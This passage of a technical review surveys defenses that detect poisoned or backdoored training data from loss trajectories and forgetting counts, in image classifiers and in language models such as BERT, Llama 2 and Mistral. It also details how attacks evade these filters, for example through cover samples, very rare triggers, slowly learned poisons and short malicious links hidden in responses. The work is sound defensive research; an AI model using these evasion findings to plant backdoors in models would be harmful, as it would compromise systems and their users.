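A dataset of 50,000 images with a 10% poisoning rate contains 5,000 poisoned images. Isolating 1% of the dataset selects 500 images, so even at perfect precision the detection rate cannot exceed 10%. At least 4,500 of the remaining 49,500 images are poisoned, a rate of 9.1%.

Deleting the isolated 1% of images is therefore nearly useless. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained from scratch, the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Using the same images for unlearning reduced the attack success rate to 3.04%. Deleting the 20% of images with the lowest loss and retraining reduced it to 11.21%, but at least half of those 10,000 images must have been clean.

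The isolation step thus supplies examples for unlearning rather than cleaning the dataset. A few hundred correctly identified poisoned images are often enough, because all the poisoned images share the trigger and the target class. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. The highest remaining rate was 29.81%, for an attack that combines features of existing classes instead of adding a foreign pattern.

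On a dataset with no poison, the method isolates and unlearns 500 clean images. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, this reduced clean accuracy slightly, from 89.12% to 88.41%.

### Poisons that break the assumption

The ranking uses a single value from each loss trajectory, and only low values count as suspicious. For the isolated set to be pure, at least 500 poisoned images must have a lower loss at epoch 20 than almost every clean image. To clean the dataset with a loss threshold, a defender would need nearly all the poisoned images to meet this condition.

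Label flips are the simplest violation of the assumption that poisoned examples reach low loss early in training, since they have no trigger and the model learns them late. Backdoors can violate it too. Li and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Shen and Sanghavi that found networks more accurate on clean examples early in training, but note that it covered only simple patch attacks. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Li and colleagues' own patch experiments showed the reverse, and *BackdoorBench* also found patch attacks whose loss fell more slowly than that of clean data.

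Anti-Backdoor Learning can miss nearly all the poisoned images when the trigger is rare. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, retested the method by training for 10 epochs and isolating the 5% of images with the lowest loss. With a patch on 5% of CIFAR-10, it detected 95% of the poisoned images. With the same patch on 0.3%, or 150 images, it detected 2%, fewer than the 5% that random selection would find. Without a defense, the rarer trigger still worked on 99% of test images. Detection of a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern fell similarly, from 93% to 1%.

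These failures occurred below the rates that Li and colleagues tested. At a poisoning rate of 1%, their full method still reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 3.01%.

An attacker can also slow down learning by adding cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These train the model to ignore the trigger, which counteracts the poisoned images that train it to predict the attacker's label. Against such an attack, Guo and colleagues found that low-loss isolation detected none of the poisoned images, at either 5% or 0.3%. But Chen and colleagues report that the full method cut the success rate of a related adaptive attack from 96.46% to 4.77%. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two groups used different training settings and Chen and colleagues give no detection rate for this attack.

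Some attacks without cover samples also succeeded at a poisoning rate of 10%. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tried six values of $\gamma$ for each attack and kept the best result. An attack that slightly warps the image still succeeded 55.81% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.92% on the traffic signs. A faint overlay succeeded 99.99% of the time on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger consider the method sensitive to $\gamma$ because models learn different triggers at different speeds. Li and colleagues had found precision insensitive to $\gamma$, but they had tested this only with a patch trigger.

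Gao and colleagues give partial backdoors and a clean-label attack called Narcissus as further counterexamples.

Whether poisoned images have lower or higher loss also depends on the training procedure. Zhao and Wressnegger describe a defense by Huang and colleagues (2022) that first trains most of the network without labels and then fits the last layer to the labels for 10 epochs. During those epochs, the network learns clean images faster, and poisoned images have higher loss. This is presumably because training without labels gave the network no opportunity to connect the trigger with the target class.

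### Later defenses that start from early loss

Newer methods mostly start from low loss and add a second source of evidence. Chen and colleagues treat the 1% of images with the lowest loss as probable poisons and the 20% with the highest loss as probable clean images, then look for the internal features that differ most between the two groups. They sort the whole dataset by those features and repeat the process several times. Across the seven attacks in the table above, this raised the average detection rate from 90.64% to 99.95% and lowered the false positive rate from 1.07% to 0.06%.

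Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a network to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible. It starts with 20 epochs of ordinary training and takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. A new network trains on this half and unlearns the other, and its losses determine the next split. Over 20 rounds, the network becomes better at recognizing the trigger and worse at recognizing ordinary images, which widens the gap between the two. The defender then uses the network from the first round to recover some wrongly flagged clean images, and retrains on everything that still looks clean.

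HARVEY also replaces cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy when it splits the data. For a single assigned label this is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\,\big(1-p(y \mid x;\theta)\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. Both losses depend only on $p$, so they rank the examples in the same order. The advantage of the new one is its fixed range from 0 to $C$, which lets the defender split at $C/2$, or a probability of 0.5, without knowing how many poisons there are. In six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, HARVEY detected 99.71% of poisoned images on average, with a precision of 65.96%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, that means deleting roughly 2,600 clean images along with the poisons. Accuracy hardly suffered (93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defense), and attack success rates stayed below 2%.

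Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an attacker who fills part of the dataset with copies of one clean image, which the network learns as easily as a trigger. HARVEY deleted more clean images but still blocked the attacks. The same trick could do more harm to a defense with a fixed 1% quota, because 500 copies would fill it.

Other methods give the defender a few images known to be clean. Guo and colleagues tested one, ESTI, which uses these images to train an auxiliary network and combines it with early loss. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it detected every patched image in CIFAR-10 but none in Imagenette. Their own method also uses clean images, ten per class, but does not assume that poisons are easy to learn. One part flags images whose labels contradict their content, which suits triggers that the model learns late. Another flags images with unusual internal features, which suits triggers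 that it learns early. On CIFAR-10, the first part alone detected 98% of the poisons in the cover-sample attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 1% of those with a patch.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* exploits the fact that triggers are learned quickly, but doesn't try to identify poisoned images. It adds a shallow branch to the deep network, and this branch learns the trigger first. Once the loss on the poisoned images has fallen, the deep part receives almost no gradient for learning the backdoor. The approach requires the trigger to be easier to learn than the content of the images, so cover samples may also make it less effective.

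## Differences in forgetting and learning speed among poisoned images

The loss curves behind low-loss isolation are averages over all poisoned images, so they don't show how much these images differ from one another. Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, counted forgetting events for each poisoned image. They blended a picture into 2,500 CIFAR-10 images at 15% strength, gave these images the target label, and trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for 60 epochs. There was one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones.

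The network never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images. It forgot 17.0% of them once and 16.9% at least twice. A follow-up by Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, found a similar split with a slightly smaller network, which never forgot about 62% over five runs. (This Li is not the first author of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.)

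The formula in the follow-up does not correct for images that the network never learned, so the "never forgotten" group may include some of them. Neither paper counts forgetting on the clean images in the same runs, so these counts alone cannot show whether poisoned images are forgotten more or less often than clean ones.

When Xia and colleagues added more poisoned images, the number that the network forgot more than once stayed about the same, while the number that it never forgot grew. They suggest that the trigger is so easy to learn that, with enough examples, differences between the images no longer appear. This fits the linear model from the earlier sections, in which every additional poisoned image pushes all the others toward the target label. An image's forgetting count therefore depends on how many other images are poisoned, since otherwise doubling the number of poisoned images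 would roughly double the number forgotten more than once.

Forgetting counts also depend on the length of training. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, recorded forgetting events on poisoned programs while fine-tuning pretrained code models. Across five types of trigger, no program had more than two forgetting events, and at most 4.8% had two. When the trigger was a renamed identifier, 96.4% had none. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short training, which converges within three to five epochs. With one check per epoch, five epochs allow at most two forgetting events, so this limit alone may explain the absence of higher counts. Forgetting counts would therefore give a detector very little information in this setting.

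### Often-forgotten images and the strength of the backdoor

Xia and colleagues tested which poisoned images matter most by removing increasing numbers of them and measuring the attack success rate with those that remained. Removing images at random weakened the attack from the start, but removing the least-forgotten ones first had almost no effect until 40% were gone. The success rate declined between 40% and 60%, then fell quickly when the removals began to include forgotten images.

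The decline between 40% and 60% shows that the never-forgotten images contribute something to the attack, since the experiment had removed no others by that point. They seem largely redundant, in that the network can lose many of them as long as enough other poisoned images remain. Li and colleagues found that removing up to about 60% had a negligible effect. They also found that removing the most-forgotten images first damaged the attack more than removing images at random.

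A plausible reason is that the network can still learn about the trigger from an often-forgotten image. An example produces smaller updates as the model fits it, so a poisoned image that the network classifies confidently from the second epoch onward contributes little to later training, while one that it repeatedly forgets continues to produce large updates.

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in the curvature of the loss surface, which describes how quickly the gradient of the loss changes from one input to another. They computed the gradient with respect to the pixels, first for a clean image $x$ and then for the same image with the trigger $k$ added, and took the size of the difference:

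$$\gamma(x) = \big\|\nabla_x L(x+k) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|.$$

A small $\gamma(x)$ means the loss responds to small pixel changes in nearly the same way with and without the trigger. Li and colleagues interpret this as a smooth decision boundary between the clean image and its poisoned copy. The formula measures curvature only roughly, because it approximates a second derivative over a step as large as the trigger.

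Li and colleagues compared 500 poisoned images with high forgetting counts to 500 random ones and found that the often-forgotten images tended to have lower curvature. But low curvature did not reliably make a poisoned set more effective. The 500 images with the lowest curvature produced a stronger backdoor than the 500 with the highest, yet both sets did worse than 500 random images. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a lack of diversity in the two extreme sets. If they are right, how much an image contributes to the backdoor depends on the other poisoned images in the set, so the effect of a filter missing one image depends on which others it missed.

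A defender also could not easily predict which images would make harmful poisons. When the target class was "truck", cars made up 18.8% of the more effective poisons, although each class accounts for only 10% of CIFAR-10. But randomly chosen poisons with the same mix of classes succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 84.0% for an even mix. Images that worked well with one blended picture as the trigger sometimes worked well with other pictures and sometimes worked poorly, so Li and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends on the combination of image and trigger.

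*BackdoorBench* similarly reports that difficult images, those on which a normally trained model had low confidence or high entropy (probability spread over many classes), mostly made no better poisons than random images. The forgetting counts that predicted a poison's contribution came instead from training on the poisoned data. Attackers can also use such statistics when choosing which examples to poison.

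### Poisoned and clean images in the same run

*BackdoorBench* compares the forgetting ratios of poisoned and clean images for a blended trigger on CIFAR-10. The forgetting ratio is the share of a group of images that the model forgets from one epoch to the next. The ratio for poisoned images fell as the poisoning rate rose and as the trigger became stronger. It dropped below the ratio for clean images only when the poisoning rate and trigger strength were both high enough. When the trigger was rare or faint, the model forgot poisoned images more often than clean ones.

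The January 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* stated without qualification that a model hardly forgets a poisoned image once it has memorized it. The July 2024 revision limits this claim to strong, frequent triggers. The direction of the detection signal can therefore change within a single type of attack. Somewhere between the two extremes, poisoned and clean images must have about the same forgetting ratio, and there the average would not distinguish them.

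*BackdoorBench* reports loss curves for three attacks, whose triggers are a small patch, a blended picture and sinusoidal stripes. In most settings, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the difference grew with the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger. The exceptions were the slowly learned patch attacks mentioned in the previous section, which still succeeded on most test images after training.

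A likely reason, given in *BackdoorBench*, is that data augmentation damages the patch during training. A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. If training shifts each image at random by up to four pixels in each direction, and the trigger is a three-by-three-pixel patch in one corner, then a shift of three or four pixels toward either adjacent edge pushes the patch out completely. The probability of this is 2/9 along each axis, so the patch disappears from $1-(7/9)^2$, or about 40%, of the copies. It stays whole in only $(5/9)^2$, or 31%.

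If a model had learned the trigger perfectly but gave the copies without a patch a 5% probability of the target label, those copies would have a loss of 3.0 and would alone add about 1.2 to the average loss on poisoned images. They would also cause a forgetting event whenever a damaged copy followed an intact one. A blended trigger covers the whole image, so a small shift leaves most of the trigger in place. This explanation is still a conjecture because *BackdoorBench* reports no matching run without augmentation.

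The most extreme reversal involves a clean-label attack that perturbs the content of the images and adds a patch. *BackdoorBench* ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against this attack and examined the 500 images that the method isolated for their low loss. All 500 were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none were at 5%, where random selection would have found about 25. The poisoned images at 5% must therefore have had higher losses than the isolated clean ones, which makes sense if the perturbed content was hard to learn and the network had not yet learned the patch.

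The 10% setting is also unusual because every image in the target class carried the trigger. A clean-label attack can use only images from that class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10. At 5%, half of the class's images carried the trigger, and the network could also learn the class from the ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues' much better result against a similar attack was for a poisoning rate of 8%, which is closer to the easy 10% case.

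Gradients behaved more consistently than loss or forgetting. *BackdoorBench* measured how closely the updates from a group of images agree by dividing the squared mean of each parameter's gradient by its variance. For the blended trigger, this ratio was much higher among poisoned images than among clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength tested. At a rate of 0.1%, however, there were too few poisoned images for their combined updates to dominate training, which explains how the model can learn them slowly and often forget them even though their gradients agree strongly. The ratio cannot directly serve as a detector, because computing it for the poisoned group requires knowing which images are poisoned.

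### What a filter based on forgetting would miss

In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, deleting only the images that the network forgets most would miss a large part of the poisoned set, and so would deleting only those that it never forgets. A defender might choose the first group by treating poisoned images like mislabeled ones, or the second on the theory that triggers are easy to learn. The table applies their percentages to the experiment's 2,500 poisoned images.

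| Images the filter deletes | Poisoned images deleted | Poisoned images left |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten at least twice | about 420 | about 2,080 |
| Forgotten at least once | about 850 | about 1,650 |
| Never forgotten | about 1,650 | about 850 |

A filter that deletes never-forgotten images catches the most poison but leaves the images that contribute most to the backdoor. In the removal experiments, Li and colleagues removed 60% of the poisoned images, all of them never forgotten, and saw almost no loss of attack strength. Xia and colleagues saw attack strength fall steeply only after that point. A filter that detects around 60% of the poisoned images could therefore leave the backdoor nearly intact.

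By contrast, a filter that deletes often-forgotten images misses many more poisoned images, but each one does less harm. It is less clear whether 1,650 never-forgotten images would be enough for the attack. Li and colleagues report that 500 random poisoned images gave an average success rate of 87.1% across 16 training setups. More than three times as many weaker images could plausibly do as well, particularly since some would probably become forgettable once the others were gone, but neither paper gives a success rate for this case.

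The removal experiments also simplify the defender's task, because they delete only images already known to be poisoned. A real filter would delete clean images too. In the study by Toneva and colleagues, 31.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable in all five runs. If the same share of the 50,000 clean images here were never forgotten, a filter for never-forgotten images would delete at least 15,650 of them along with the 1,650 poisoned ones, so fewer than 10% of the deleted images would be poisoned. This is only a rough estimate, because the networks and training lengths differed.

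Applying these results to loss-based filters requires assuming that never-forgotten poisons tend to have low loss. This is probably true, and if so, deleting low-loss images would also leave the more harmful poisons behind. But none of these studies measured the overlap between never-forgotten and low-loss poisons, and a forgetting count covers all of training, whereas low-loss isolation uses the loss from a single epoch.

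Leaving harmful images behind is most dangerous when the defender deletes what the filter finds and retrains on the rest. It is less dangerous in Anti-Backdoor Learning, which needs only a sample of the poisoned images for unlearning. The removal experiments don't show whether easily learned images are good enough examples for unlearning a backdoor that often-forgotten images sustain.

Direct evidence on detection is lacking. Xia and colleagues tested no defense, and Li and colleagues tested only pruning, which disables neurons in a finished model. Lee and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the more effective poisons are easier or harder to detect than random ones at the same poisoning rate. One could test this by running a filter on the full dataset, retraining on the remaining data, and comparing the attack success rate with that of a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen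 poisons.

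## SEEP and data maps of poisoned text

Dataset cartography combines confidence and variability in a data map, a scatter plot with one point for each training example. Variability increases to the right and confidence increases upward. Swayamdipta and colleagues drew such maps for four English text datasets after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on each. All four maps showed the same three regions:

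- The easy-to-learn region, at the top left, combines high confidence with low variability. Most examples lie here, and the model predicts their labels correctly in nearly every epoch.
- The hard-to-learn region, at the bottom left, combines low confidence with low variability. The model seldom predicts the assigned label.
- The ambiguous region, on the right, contains examples with high variability, for which the probability of the label changes a great deal during training.

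The points form a curve that bulges to the right, partly for arithmetic reasons. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an example with confidence $\hat{\mu}_i$ can have a variability of at most

$$\hat{\sigma}_i \le \sqrt{\hat{\mu}_i\,(1-\hat{\mu}_i)}.$$

Variability can reach at most 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, but only 0.22 at 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.99. Examples with very high confidence are therefore crowded into one corner of the map, where variability does little to distinguish them.

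### Flipped labels on the map

To find out where mislabeled examples fall on a data map, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model chooses between two words to fill a blank. They flipped only examples from the easy region, because those were the least likely to be mislabeled already. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability. Most of the movement was therefore toward the hard region, as the experiments on mislabeled images would suggest.

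A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated flipped from clean examples perfectly in a test set with equal numbers of each. With variability alone, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 70%. The test was fairly easy, since the flipped labels were all on sentences that had previously been simple for the model. But the classifier also worked on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second. It flagged about 15,000 of the more than 500,000 original examples. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample by hand and judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

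### Poisoned text in the easy region

Backdoored text can end up in the opposite corner of the map. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on four poisoned text datasets for three epochs. Its main experiments used a poisoning rate of 20%, far higher than in most of the image studies. With rare words as the trigger in SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, most of the poisoned sentences had high confidence.

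Many clean sentences also fell in the easy region, so filtering out that region would delete much of the dataset. Filtering out the hard region instead would miss most of the poison. SEEP, short for "seed and propagation", therefore uses training dynamics only to find a few examples that are almost certainly poisoned, then uses a different method to find the rest.

It also replaces confidence with a statistic that separates very confident examples more sharply:

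$$\mu_i^{\mathrm{inv}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta^{(e)})}.$$

The highest values are the most suspicious. A probability of 0.5 contributes 2 to the sum, 0.9 contributes 10, 0.99 contributes 100, and 0.999 contributes 1,000. The average therefore depends mostly on epochs in which the model is almost certain of the label, and early epochs with low probabilities have little effect.

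Take two examples with invented probabilities over three epochs:

| Example | Probability of the assigned label | Confidence | Terms of the inverse sum | Inverse statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.987 | 50, 100, 100 | 83 |
| Poisoned | 0.60, 0.999, 0.9999 | 0.866 | 2.5, 1,000, 10,000 | 3,668 |

Ordinary confidence ranks the clean example higher because the poisoned one started slowly. The inverse statistic reverses the order because the slow start barely affects the poisoned example's score.

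With three epochs, the statistic lies between a third of its largest term and the term itself. When $p$ is close to 1, the loss is approximately $1-p$, so each term is roughly 1 divided by the loss. SEEP therefore approximately ranks examples by their lowest loss across epochs. Its first stage is similar to the isolation step in Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses the loss at one fixed epoch.

### From seeds to the remaining poison

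The first stage takes the 1% of examples with the highest inverse statistic as seeds. In SST-2, that is 673 of 67,349 sentences. At a poisoning rate of 20%, even if every seed were poisoned, the seeds would make up only 5% of the poisoned examples.

The second stage searches the network's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that its final hidden layer produces for each sentence. It assumes that poisoned sentences lie close together there because they share a trigger. The search proceeds as follows:

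1. Compute the representation of every training example with the model from the last epoch.
2. Estimate how densely the seeds occupy each part of this space.
3. For every example flagged so far, find its five nearest neighbors among the unflagged examples, and flag those too.
4. Compute the average seed density at the newly flagged points, and stop once it falls below a fixed threshold.

The flagged set can grow up to sixfold each round, although overlapping neighborhoods slow this growth. The published algorithm also keeps the batch that ends the search in the flagged set, which may add some false positives.

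He and colleagues chose the 1% quota, the five neighbors and the stopping threshold in preliminary tests with the rare-word trigger on SST-2, where the top 5% of examples by inverse statistic were typically poisoned. They describe the seeds as highly precise, but they report a precision figure only for this attack, in an illustration.

### Detection and attack success

Besides SST-2, the experiments used OLID (tweets labeled as offensive or not), AG News (news articles in four categories) and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may answer them). On each dataset, He and colleagues tried four triggers: rare words such as "cf", a fixed inserted sentence, a paraphrase with an unusual sentence structure, and a set of synonym substitutions chosen by a trained model. The table gives averages over the four triggers. The last column shows how often a model trained on clean data misclassified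 the triggered test inputs as the target class.

| Dataset | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, SEEP | Attack success, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

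A clean model makes most of the same errors that make the rate for OLID look poor. SEEP detected at least 99.8% of the poison on every dataset when the attack used rare words or the inserted sentence. Synonym substitution was the hardest attack to detect, and SEEP caught 90.5% of the poison on SST-2 and 93.7% on OLID.

A backdoor attack can still work when SEEP misses only a few poisoned examples. With synonym substitution on AG News, SEEP detected 99.4% of the poison, leaving roughly 100 poisoned articles among 108,000. The attack still succeeded 20.1% of the time, while the clean model made the same error on 1.3% of inputs.

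On SST-2, by contrast, the poisoned sentences that SEEP missed seem to have been weak poisons. More than 1,000 remained after filtering, yet the attack succeeded only 29.4% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the clean model. Without a defense, poisoning 1% of SST-2, or about 670 sentences, gave a success rate of 83.9%. The image experiments on forgetting suggested that a filter for easy examples leaves the most harmful poison behind. SEEP may avoid this because its second stage flags examples by their representation, even if the model learned them slowly. The sentences it misses probably have representations close to those of clean sentences because the trigger hardly affects them.

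False positives were most common on AG News, where SEEP flagged 23% of the clean articles under the inserted-sentence attack. According to He and colleagues, poisoned articles lay farther apart in this dataset, so the search picked up clean articles between them. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the average rates for AG News imply a precision of 65%. However, the reported sizes of the filtered datasets fit these rates only if about 11% of AG News was poisoned, which would put precision slightly below 50%.

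Losing these articles lowered average accuracy on AG News only from 94.4% to 94.2%. A possible reason, offered by Swayamdipta and colleagues, is that many easy examples are redundant. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for one trained on the full dataset. On datasets without poison, filtering with SEEP lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

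### What each stage contributes

To test the first stage alone, He and colleagues skipped propagation and deleted only the examples with the highest inverse statistic. They deleted as many examples as SEEP would have, a number that a defender relying on training dynamics alone would not know. Against the inserted sentence, this worked almost as well as SEEP, with attack success rates of 4.1% on SST-2 and 5.2% on QNLI, compared with 2.3% and 4.8% for SEEP. Against synonym substitution it did much worse, with rates of 95.6% on SST-2 and 48.8% on QNLI, compared with 29.4% and 15.6% for SEEP. He and colleagues suggest that the model needs more training to connect a subtle trigger with the target label, so fewer of these poisons stand out within three epochs.

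Propagation, in turn, depends on good seeds. The next table compares the full method with a version that chose its seeds by ordinary confidence.

| Dataset and trigger | Ordinary confidence: detection rate | Ordinary confidence: false positive rate | Inverse statistic: detection rate | Inverse statistic: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 79.3% | 26.3% | 100.0% | 0.03% |
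| SST-2, synonyms | 62.6% | 46.2% | 90.5% | 5.7% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 89.5% | 19.8% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| QNLI, synonyms | 100.0% | 87.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

A few clean examples among the seeds are enough to lead the search into clean parts of the dataset. He et al. write that ordinary confidence at least leaves no poisoned examples undetected, but their figures show this in only one of the four tests.

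He and colleagues did not test propagation from random seeds. The closest comparison is with DAN, which uses clean validation data to find outliers in the hidden representations. Against synonym substitution, DAN had a detection rate of 99.3% on QNLI, nearly matching SEEP, but only 27.1% on SST-2. The value of the seeds therefore seems to depend on how clearly the representations already separate poisoned text from clean text.

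Anti-Backdoor Learning also starts from a small set of low-loss examples, but uses them for unlearning. On text, it left the attack success rate at 1% or below in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and above 92% in the other nine. This split would be expected if unlearning works when the isolated examples are poisoned and does not help when they are clean. He and colleagues attribute another failure, on QNLI at a poisoning rate of 1%, to misidentified seeds.

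SEEP held up better when poison was rare. With 1% of the examples poisoned, it cut the success rate of synonym-substitution attacks from 83.9% to 26.3% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 29.6% on QNLI. But its seed quota is fixed at 1% of the training data, so lower poisoning rates would force it to include clean seeds. At a rate of 0.3%, at least 70% of the seeds would be clean, and the search would spread from those as well. He et al. did not test rates this low.

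### Fine-tuning with little poison

SEEP works because the model learns the trigger within three epochs. With less poison, the model may still be learning it when a short fine-tuning run ends. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned the data for instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to carry out tasks described in words. They used about 5,000 examples from ten classification datasets, including 100 dirty-label poisons that mentioned James Bond. These strongly negative texts, labeled "positive", taught the model to treat other negative texts about James Bond as positive.

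Wan and colleagues found that poisoned examples had unusually high loss, the reverse of the pattern in SEEP. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for two epochs and ranked the examples by loss. Deleting the 6.3% with the highest loss, about 315 examples, removed 50 poisoned examples, half of the total, with a precision of 16%. After retraining, the attack success rate was 35.2%, compared with 92.8% without a defense, and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

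The result depended heavily on when they measured the loss:

| Epochs of training before measurement | Share of the dataset to delete to remove half of the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

By epoch 6 the ranking was slightly worse than chance, since random deletion would need 50%. Before fine-tuning, most of the examples were difficult for the model. After two epochs it had learned the clean examples but not the poisoned ones, and by epoch 6 it had learned both.

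Several differences from SEEP could explain the reversal. Only about 2% of the examples were poisoned, and the attackers chose texts that contradicted their new label. The model had processed 200 poisoned examples by the end of epoch 2, whereas BERT processed more than 13,000 in its first epoch on SST-2. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore can't know whether to delete the low-loss or the high-loss examples.

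A short training run at least keeps the backdoor weak. Stopping after two epochs limited the attack success rate to 21.4%, a lower rate than filtering achieved, but also reduced accuracy by 4.5%. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language models, trained models for up to six epochs so that poison in 1% of the data could take full effect.

Swayamdipta and colleagues found that stopping training early hardly changed which WinoGrande examples had high variability. That is encouraging for data maps built from short runs, but it is little evidence about where poisoned examples would fall on them. The correlation between short-run and full-run rankings could remain high even if 2% of the dataset moved from one end to the other.

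Like the forgetting counts on code models, correctness carries little information in such short runs. After three epochs it can take only four values.

### Models that generate text

He and colleagues obtained similar results with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Mistral, but the models still chose from a fixed set of labels. Wan and colleagues' detection experiments and Telltale's tests on text also used classification tasks. A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that tests confidence, forgetting events or loss trajectories for detecting poisoned data in generative fine-tuning.

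These statistics would need some changes for that purpose. When the target is a whole response instead of a label, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time:

$$p(y \mid x;\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1};\theta).$$

If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the product of those probabilities is about $10^{-60}$. SEEP's inverse statistic would then be almost exactly 1 for nearly every long response, clean or poisoned.

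The average loss per token avoids this problem but can hide a short piece of poison. Suppose an attacker adds a malicious link of ten tokens to a 200-token response with an average loss of 1.0. Even if the model learns to predict the link perfectly, the average falls only to 0.95, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between responses. Separate trajectories for each token or short passage might show the link more clearly, but they require storing and comparing many more values.

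Existing filters for generative fine-tuning do not track individual examples over the course of training. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups responses by their wording, since poisoned responses with the same malicious output resemble one another. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes each example's gradient before fine-tuning and flags examples whose gradients spread over unusually many directions. *PoTS* (2025) follows training over time, but it checks whole updates between successive checkpoints to catch a dishonest trainer and does not score individual examples.

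Any method based on training dynamics also has to record them while training on the right mixture of data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, but learns it reliably when also trained on clean examples with the same task and format. A defender who trains on a suspicious file alone could therefore miss a trigger that would work after training on the full dataset.

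### Pretraining with one pass over the data

In pretraining, a language model typically processes each document about once, so there is no trajectory to record unless the defender runs extra evaluations. Without them, the only loss available is the one computed when the model trains on the document. For poisoned documents, this loss should depend on the order in which the model sees them. The first few would have high loss, while later ones would have unusually low loss if the model had already learned the trigger from earlier ones. A filter that flags only high-loss or only low-loss documents would then miss some of the poison.

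The defender could instead measure the loss on every document at several checkpoints. Computing a loss without updating the model takes roughly a third as much computation as training on the same text, so doing this at six checkpoints would triple the total computation. Measuring only a random sample of documents would take less, but the sample might contain almost no poison.

Larger datasets make detection harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If documents have the same average length, the poisoning rate in the largest training set is about one forty-third of that in the smallest, so a detector with fixed detection and false positive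 rates has lower precision on the largest set.

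## BaDLoss and distance from verified clean loss trajectories

A defender who doesn't know whether the poisons in a dataset are easy or hard to learn can look for examples that differ from clean ones in either direction. Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), which compares each example's loss trajectory with those of a few verified clean examples and deletes the examples that differ most. The idea comes from Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics (MAP-D), a method for sorting training data into types.

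### Sorting examples by comparison with known groups

Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, designed MAP-D for datasets with several kinds of problem at once, such as mislabeled images and rare ones, which a high-loss filter can't tell apart. MAP-D uses probes, which are small groups of training examples whose type the defender already knows. Siddiqui and colleagues made most of their probes automatically, for example by giving some images random labels and adding noise to others, and used 250 examples of each type.

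MAP-D records the loss on every example after each epoch. For each example, it finds the 20 probes with the closest loss trajectories by Euclidean distance. It estimates the probability that the example belongs to a given type as the share of these probes that do. If 15 of the 20 are mislabeled, for instance, the estimated probability that the example is mislabeled is 75%.

On new ImageNet images of known type, MAP-D chose the right type about 82% of the time when there were four types, compared with 25% for guessing. With six types, two of which had overlapping trajectories, it was right about 78% of the time. MAP-D also helped to correct wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with extremely noisy labels, the resulting model reached about 59% accuracy, compared with about 47% for an earlier method for correcting labels.

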